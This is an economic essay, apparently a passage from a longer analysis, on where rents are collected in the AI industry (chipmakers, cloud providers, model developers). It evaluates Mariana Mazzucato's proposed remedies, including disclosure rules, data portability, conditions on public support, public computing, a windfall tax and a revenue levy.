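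Integration can also benefit customers. When a cloud company and a developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays both. A single company doing both jobs may charge less.

The advantage has not kept rivals out. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users although OpenAI owned no major search engine, phone system or office suite. Anthropic had 950 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and reported 11,900 in its prospectus (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Both companies grew while their models were clearly among the best. If models become hard to tell apart, more people may settle for whichever one is already on their phone.

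Chipmakers are also moving into distribution. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The purchase would give Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, control of a site where its competitors' customers find free models.

### Who is collecting a rent

OpenAI's accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers are already extracting rents. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), but its operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is a loss of about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion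 in the quarter to 25 October, an operating profit of 67 cents per dollar. Computing power is the largest cost of creating a model, and chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, so much of the money investors put into developers ends up with chipmakers.

Nvidia is the company most likely to be collecting a rent. At its gross margin of about 75%, a chip that costs $10,000 to produce sells for around $40,000. Nvidia spent only another 8% of revenue on research, administration and other operating expenses. Margins this high would be unlikely to last if several companies sold equally good chips in sufficient quantity.

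Not all of the profit is a lasting rent. Some is Schumpeterian, the reward for designing better chips before others did. Some comes from a chip shortage, which would raise prices even if there were several sellers. Nvidia also takes a risk by committing to $390 billion of supplies that it may not be able to sell. Korinek and Vipra expect such high returns to attract investment in new capacity. If they are right, Nvidia's margin should shrink. The company forecasts a gross margin of 71–72% for the next quarter, a small fall that could just as well come from the cost of launching new products.

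The cloud companies are harder to judge. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, but revenue doesn't account for the cost of buildings, electricity and chips, or show the return on the capital invested. The companies' contracts suggest they have bargaining power. Anthropic has signed agreements worth $630 billion for computing capacity and equipment with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount, so it must pay even if it doesn't need the capacity. But a supplier might reasonably demand such terms before building a data centre for one customer, so the terms alone don't establish a rent.

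Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because its rising value increased the accounting cost of notes that investors could convert into shares. Excluding that and other items, including employees' share-based pay, it made a profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. That is not obviously more than a competitive return, especially for a company taking large risks.

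According to the prospectus, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Better use of its chips could explain the increase, and so could an ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow. If the ratio kept rising after cheaper models had caught up, market power would become the more likely explanation.

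Looking at one company at a time can also miss rents, because some companies invest or operate in several layers. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia in OpenAI, so the suppliers would share in any rents the developers collect later. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, builds models and owns a search engine where it can offer them. It could run its assistant at a loss for years and recover the money from search advertising, and the assistant's accounts would show no rent.

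## The remedies she proposes and how they would work

Mazzucato has proposed her remedies in separate essays, mostly with co-authors. Some of the remedies would reduce the rents that AI companies can collect, while others would leave the rents in place and give the public a share.

### Disclosure and audits

In *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato proposed that regulators address rents that do not show up in financial accounts by making platforms publish their operating metrics (the figures they use to run a service) and details of how they turn users' attention into money. At Amazon, these could include the share of clicks that go to advertisements. Ordinary accounts leave such figures out because shoppers pay nothing to search.

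In 2024 Mazzucato and Strauss suggested putting this information in the 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the financial regulator. Each platform would state what its algorithms optimise for and how it makes money from its users. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares, so such a rule could soon cover them. A year later, Mazzucato and Valletti called for mandatory audits of algorithms to show how AI systems profit from users' attention.

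The equivalent report for an AI assistant might cover how many shopping answers carry advertisements, how many clicks those advertisements attract, and how often the assistant recommends companies that pay its owner. Suppose OpenAI reported that advertisers made 20% of the kettles ChatGPT recommended one year and 35% the next. Auditors would then know to examine the kettle recommendations, though the rise alone would not prove that payment had influenced them.

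Companies could still choose vague or flattering figures, like OpenAI's unexplained "consumer trust metrics". O'Reilly, writing alone in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), took a solution from financial reporting, where companies follow common accounting standards. Even well-defined figures have little effect unless somebody acts on them. Mazzucato and Strauss hoped that disclosure would help investors and regulators distinguish earned profits from unearned rents, but an investor who learns that more clicks are going to advertisements may buy more shares.

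O'Reilly and Strauss have continued this work without Mazzucato in the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council in New York. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), they and Sruly Rosenblat asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the real passage from a book among several paraphrases. It recognised paywalled passages from O'Reilly Media's books often enough to suggest that OpenAI had trained on them. The evidence is indirect, and O'Reilly has an interest in the result because he founded the publisher. Mazzucato complained in *Resisting Digital Feudalism* that OpenAI and Anthropic hide the sources of their training data. If companies had to list those sources, researchers would not have to infer them from tests like this one.

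### Making it easier to leave

Attention rents last longer when users find it hard to leave. Mazzucato and Strauss would require companies to let users take their data to a rival (data portability) and to make their services work with those of other companies (interoperability). In AI, these rules would let a ChatGPT user move three years of conversations to Claude, and let an office worker use Claude inside Microsoft's software as easily as Microsoft's own assistant.

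Those conversations may include medical worries and other people's secrets, so each transfer creates a privacy risk. The same rule would help an advertising-funded assistant import a detailed record of what a new user wants. Regulators could forbid companies to use imported conversations for advertising, but they would then have to check that companies obeyed.

### Conditions on public support

Disclosure and portability rules deal with a business model that companies have already chosen. Mazzucato would rather governments acted earlier, through what she calls market shaping, in which public action sets the direction and terms of a market from the start instead of correcting its failures later.

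Mazzucato and Gernone gave two precedents in 2024. The US military research agency DARPA helped coordinate the early internet around the "end-to-end" principle, under which the network delivers everyone's data neutrally and anyone can build a new service on it. The satellite navigation system GPS was also a military project, and the US government deliberately degraded the civilian signal. Under President Clinton, the government made GPS more useful to civilians, and new navigation and delivery services followed.

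In both cases the government had paid for the technology and could set the terms, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. The internet is also an awkward precedent because Google and Amazon built their businesses on its open network and still became gatekeepers, so an open network did not prevent rents in the services built on it.

A government can influence companies it doesn't own by attaching terms to the public money or contracts they want, an approach called conditionality. The terms Mazzucato and Gernone propose include clear goals, high labour and environmental standards, more openness, and a share of the profits for the public.

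Mazzucato's main example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered about $53 billion to semiconductor manufacturers in the United States. She discusses it in *The Common Good Economy* (2026), in a passage that Fortune published as *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (2026). Companies could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks. Those with projects above $150 million had to provide childcare plans and share profits above a threshold with the government. Such a profit share targets rent fairly well, because a company earning only an ordinary return pays nothing if the government sets the threshold correctly.

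In the same passage, Mazzucato describes a missed opportunity from 2009, when the US Department of Energy guaranteed loans of $465 million to Tesla and $500 million to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt two years later. The Tesla agreement gave the government three million shares only if the company failed. Mazzucato argues that the government should have received shares if Tesla succeeded, to cover its losses on Solyndra. She puts Tesla's 2013 share price between $258 and $479, but it stayed below $200 all year. Even at $100, three million shares would have been worth $300 million, more than half of the Solyndra guarantee.

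She then applies the argument to AI. DARPA paid for research on speech recognition in the 1970s, when no company could have sold the results, and kept funding language technology through the 1980s and 1990s. Because taxpayers took these early risks, she writes, public institutions could keep a stake in the returns from AI, "whether through equity, licensing or public data ownership". Her history supports a public claim on voice assistants better than one on today's chatbots, whose basic design came from Google researchers in 2017. It is also late to negotiate over research the government paid for decades ago, so future support is a more realistic basis for a bargain.

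AI companies still need much of that support. Kapoor (2026), in *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, describes a planned German data centre that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households but employ only about 120 people. He proposes that developers help pay for expanding the grid and add renewable generation, and that researchers and smaller firms get access to any computing power built with public money. Connections to a crowded grid are scarce, so a government that gives one away may be handing the developer a rent.

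Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who blame excessive rules for holding back growth, object that such conditions discourage investment. Mazzucato concedes that too many conditions can stifle entrepreneurship, but replies that every contract contains terms and that some terms make companies innovate to qualify for support. She gives no test for when there are too many conditions, and she thinks the CHIPS Act should have gone further, for example by requiring workers' representatives on company boards. An AI company that can raise money privately may turn down a grant with many conditions, though it would find it harder to turn down electricity offered on the same terms.

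### Public computing and smaller firms

Mazzucato and Valletti also want governments to supply AI themselves. They called on the UK to build public AI infrastructure modeled on EuroStack, an initiative to strengthen Europe's own supply of digital technology. Others use the term "public AI" for similar plans. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* credits the phrase to Schneier and Sanders, and takes its understanding of "public" from Mazzucato's work with Eaves and Vasconcellos.

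A public computing centre could limit what cloud companies charge. If a cloud company asks $3 an hour for a chip that costs it $2 to provide, including a normal return, customers could instead use a public centre that charges $2. This would limit prices only if the centre had room for enough customers. Kapoor reports that European investment in supercomputers and "AI Factories", the EU's public computing centres for AI, should reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. By comparison, Anthropic's computing contracts alone come to $630 billion.

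Mazzucato and Valletti partly anticipated this problem. They wrote that the UK should connect and organise existing computing resources, and need not replace everything that large technology companies own. This would cost less, and a modest public network could serve universities and small firms even if it never trained a leading model. But it would do little to reduce any rent Nvidia collects, since a public centre would probably have to buy Nvidia's chips too.

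The two economists also want the state to act as an "investor of first resort" for smaller companies and to prefer domestic firms to dominant foreign ones. They cite the investor Ian Hogarth's view that the UK might have done better to block Google's 2014 purchase of the London AI company DeepMind. They add that proposals to reverse the purchase deserve consideration "even now".

Reversing Google's acquisition of DeepMind now would be far harder than blocking it would have been, because DeepMind develops Google's Gemini models and depends on Google's chips and data centres. An independent DeepMind would add a competitor among model developers, where competition is already fierce, and it would have to buy computing power, possibly from Google. The UK would gain a leading AI company of its own, but the rents earned on chips and cloud services would remain.

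### A windfall tax and a revenue levy

In February 2025, Mazzucato and Valletti also called for a digital windfall tax on what AI platforms gain from the open internet. The proceeds would help pay for open-source AI and public innovation. Their essay gives no rate or method for calculating the windfall, but governments usually apply windfall taxes to profits above a normal level.

In July 2025 she and Gernone proposed a levy in *AI Should Help Fund Creative Labor*, an essay for Project Syndicate. A national or multilateral agency would collect a share of the largest AI providers' gross revenues. Independent councils would then award the money as multi-year grants for creative work in many disciplines and regions.

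The two charges would fall on different companies. Suppose two hypothetical AI companies each have $20 billion of capital and $10 billion of annual revenue. If investors could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk, a competitive return would be $2 billion a year. The table compares a 1% levy on revenue with a 20% tax on profit above that return.

| | Profitable company | Loss-making company |
|---|---|---|
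| Revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Costs | $6 billion | $14 billion |
| Profit or loss | $4 billion profit | $4 billion loss |
| Profit above a competitive return | $2 billion | None |
| 1% levy on revenue | $100 million | $100 million |
| 20% tax on excess profit | $400 million | Nothing |

Unlike the tax, which is based on rent, the levy is based on sales, so the loss-making company owes $100 million despite earning no rent. It must borrow the money, raise it from investors or recover it through higher prices. Readers of the essay on the forum Lemmy made a similar objection, that the industry depended on venture capital to survive.

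A levy makes more sense as payment for something the companies use. A film studio pays for music even if the film loses money, and a developer likewise owes something for the illustrations in its training data whether or not it makes a profit. Grant councils, however, would not necessarily pay the people whose work the developer used. An illustrator with ten thousand drawings in the data might get nothing, while a theatre company with no work in it gets a grant. Distributing the money through grants avoids the almost impossible task of valuing each drawing, but it makes the levy more a tax to fund the arts than compensation.

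The levy is also easier to collect than a tax on excess profit. A 1% levy on the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects in 2026 would raise about $350 million. To tax excess profit, officials would have to agree on costs, capital and a fair return. Anthropic made either a loss or a profit in the first half of 2026, depending on what one counts, and Prospect reports that many industry watchers doubted the profit Anthropic declared for the second quarter. A fair tax would also let companies deduct earlier losses, so OpenAI might pay nothing for years after it became profitable. The tax would also take the same share of an innovator's Schumpeterian rent as of a lasting monopoly rent.

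As described, both charges fall on the companies that provide AI services, so neither would clearly reach Nvidia.

The windfall tax fits poorly with Mazzucato's own advice. On 7 February 2025, in *Resisting Digital Feudalism*, she warned against regulating or taxing AI "only after the fact". Four days later, she and Valletti proposed the tax. The two positions don't contradict each other, since she wants taxes alongside earlier measures, but a windfall tax clearly acts after the fact because the government takes some of the money a company has already made. The levy fits her advice better, since companies would know the rate before they invested. A profit share like the one in the CHIPS Act fits it best. It works like a tax on excess profit that both sides have agreed in advance, though it binds only companies that accept public support.

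### Other proposals for sharing AI revenue

Several people other than Mazzucato have made related proposals. The most radical is a bill from US senator Bernie Sanders. Fortune (2026) reports that it would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund. According to the LPE Project, the fund would also get seats on the companies' boards.

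OpenAI has proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Iqbal (2026) values that stake at about $42.6 billion in *When the State Joins the Cap Table* and warns about governments owning shares in companies they regulate. If worse answers made advertising in ChatGPT more profitable, a government with 5% of OpenAI would gain from the decline it was supposed to prevent. Mazzucato's suggestion of public equity carries the same risk.

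Tech Policy Press describes a milder option that is closer to her idea of conditionality. Governments would take small non-voting stakes in AI companies that benefit from public computing power, contracts or energy support.

Mazzucato does not think public ownership is enough on its own. When the Trump administration took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, she said it was "taking bits of" her 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State* but ignoring her argument that citizens should share the rewards, as Dugmore (2026) reports in *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*.

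Proposals for levies differ mainly in what they charge and who gets the money. A month before Mazzucato and Gernone's essay, Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025) proposed a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. It would support creators, public broadcasters, libraries and other heritage institutions, and public AI. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes that the UK charge for large training runs and heavy use of models, and that an independent trust pay rightsholders.

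Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argues for a levy in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*. He complains that American and Chinese companies train on European material under looser copyright rules than Mistral faces, so he has a commercial interest in a charge that his rivals would also pay. Bot Populi objects that if existing copyright bodies distribute the money, most of it will go to well-organised rightsholders in rich countries. Grant councils under a multilateral agency could avoid that if poorer countries had a say in choosing the councils' members.

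### Whether governments could carry this out

Mazzucato's programme requires governments to audit algorithms, negotiate with some of the world's richest companies and run computing centres. Yet she argued in *The Big Con* (2023), written with Rosie Collington, that reliance on consultants had weakened the state's ability to do such work. She wants governments to rebuild that ability, as the UK has begun to do with its AI Security Institute. But testing models, as the institute does, is a narrow task, and a government that signs complex deals before it has hired good negotiators may get poor terms.

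Critics doubt that governments would use such powers well even if they had the staff. In *Can Capitalism Serve the Common Good?*, a September 2026 Chicago Booth Review interview with Mazzucato, the economist Luigi Zingales said that companies keep capturing government, the institution she relies on to redesign markets, and that every lobbyist claims to serve the common good. Dugmore describes a similar worry about her "missions", ambitious public goals that governments set and then pursue with business. Public-choice theorists, who study how officials pursue their own interests, fear that these missions would become subsidies for politically connected firms.

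One of Mazzucato and Gernone's own examples supports these critics. To show how private monopolies hold back innovation, they describe how AT&T blocked a noise-reducing telephone attachment in 1955, but AT&T did so by persuading a federal regulator to ban it. Mazzucato is aware of the danger. She and Valletti criticised the UK for appointing the head of Microsoft UK to chair its industrial strategy council.

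Mazzucato relies on openness to guard against capture. In her summary of the new book, she argues that citizens should help set goals and be able to see who receives public money and on what terms. She calls it "mission-washing" when governments adopt her language but keep their old habits. The term describes a real problem, but it also makes her theory harder to test, because she can blame any failed mission on a government for not following her advice properly. When Dugmore asked at what point the theory must account for such failures, she replied that she had founded her institute to tell governments when their policies were not working.

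The revenue levy is the easiest of her remedies for a weak government to run, since it needs little more than sales figures, but it tracks rent least well. A tax on excess profit, or a profit share in a contract, would track rent better if officials could challenge a company's account of its own costs. Standard operating metrics would help them do that, which is a reason to introduce disclosure first.
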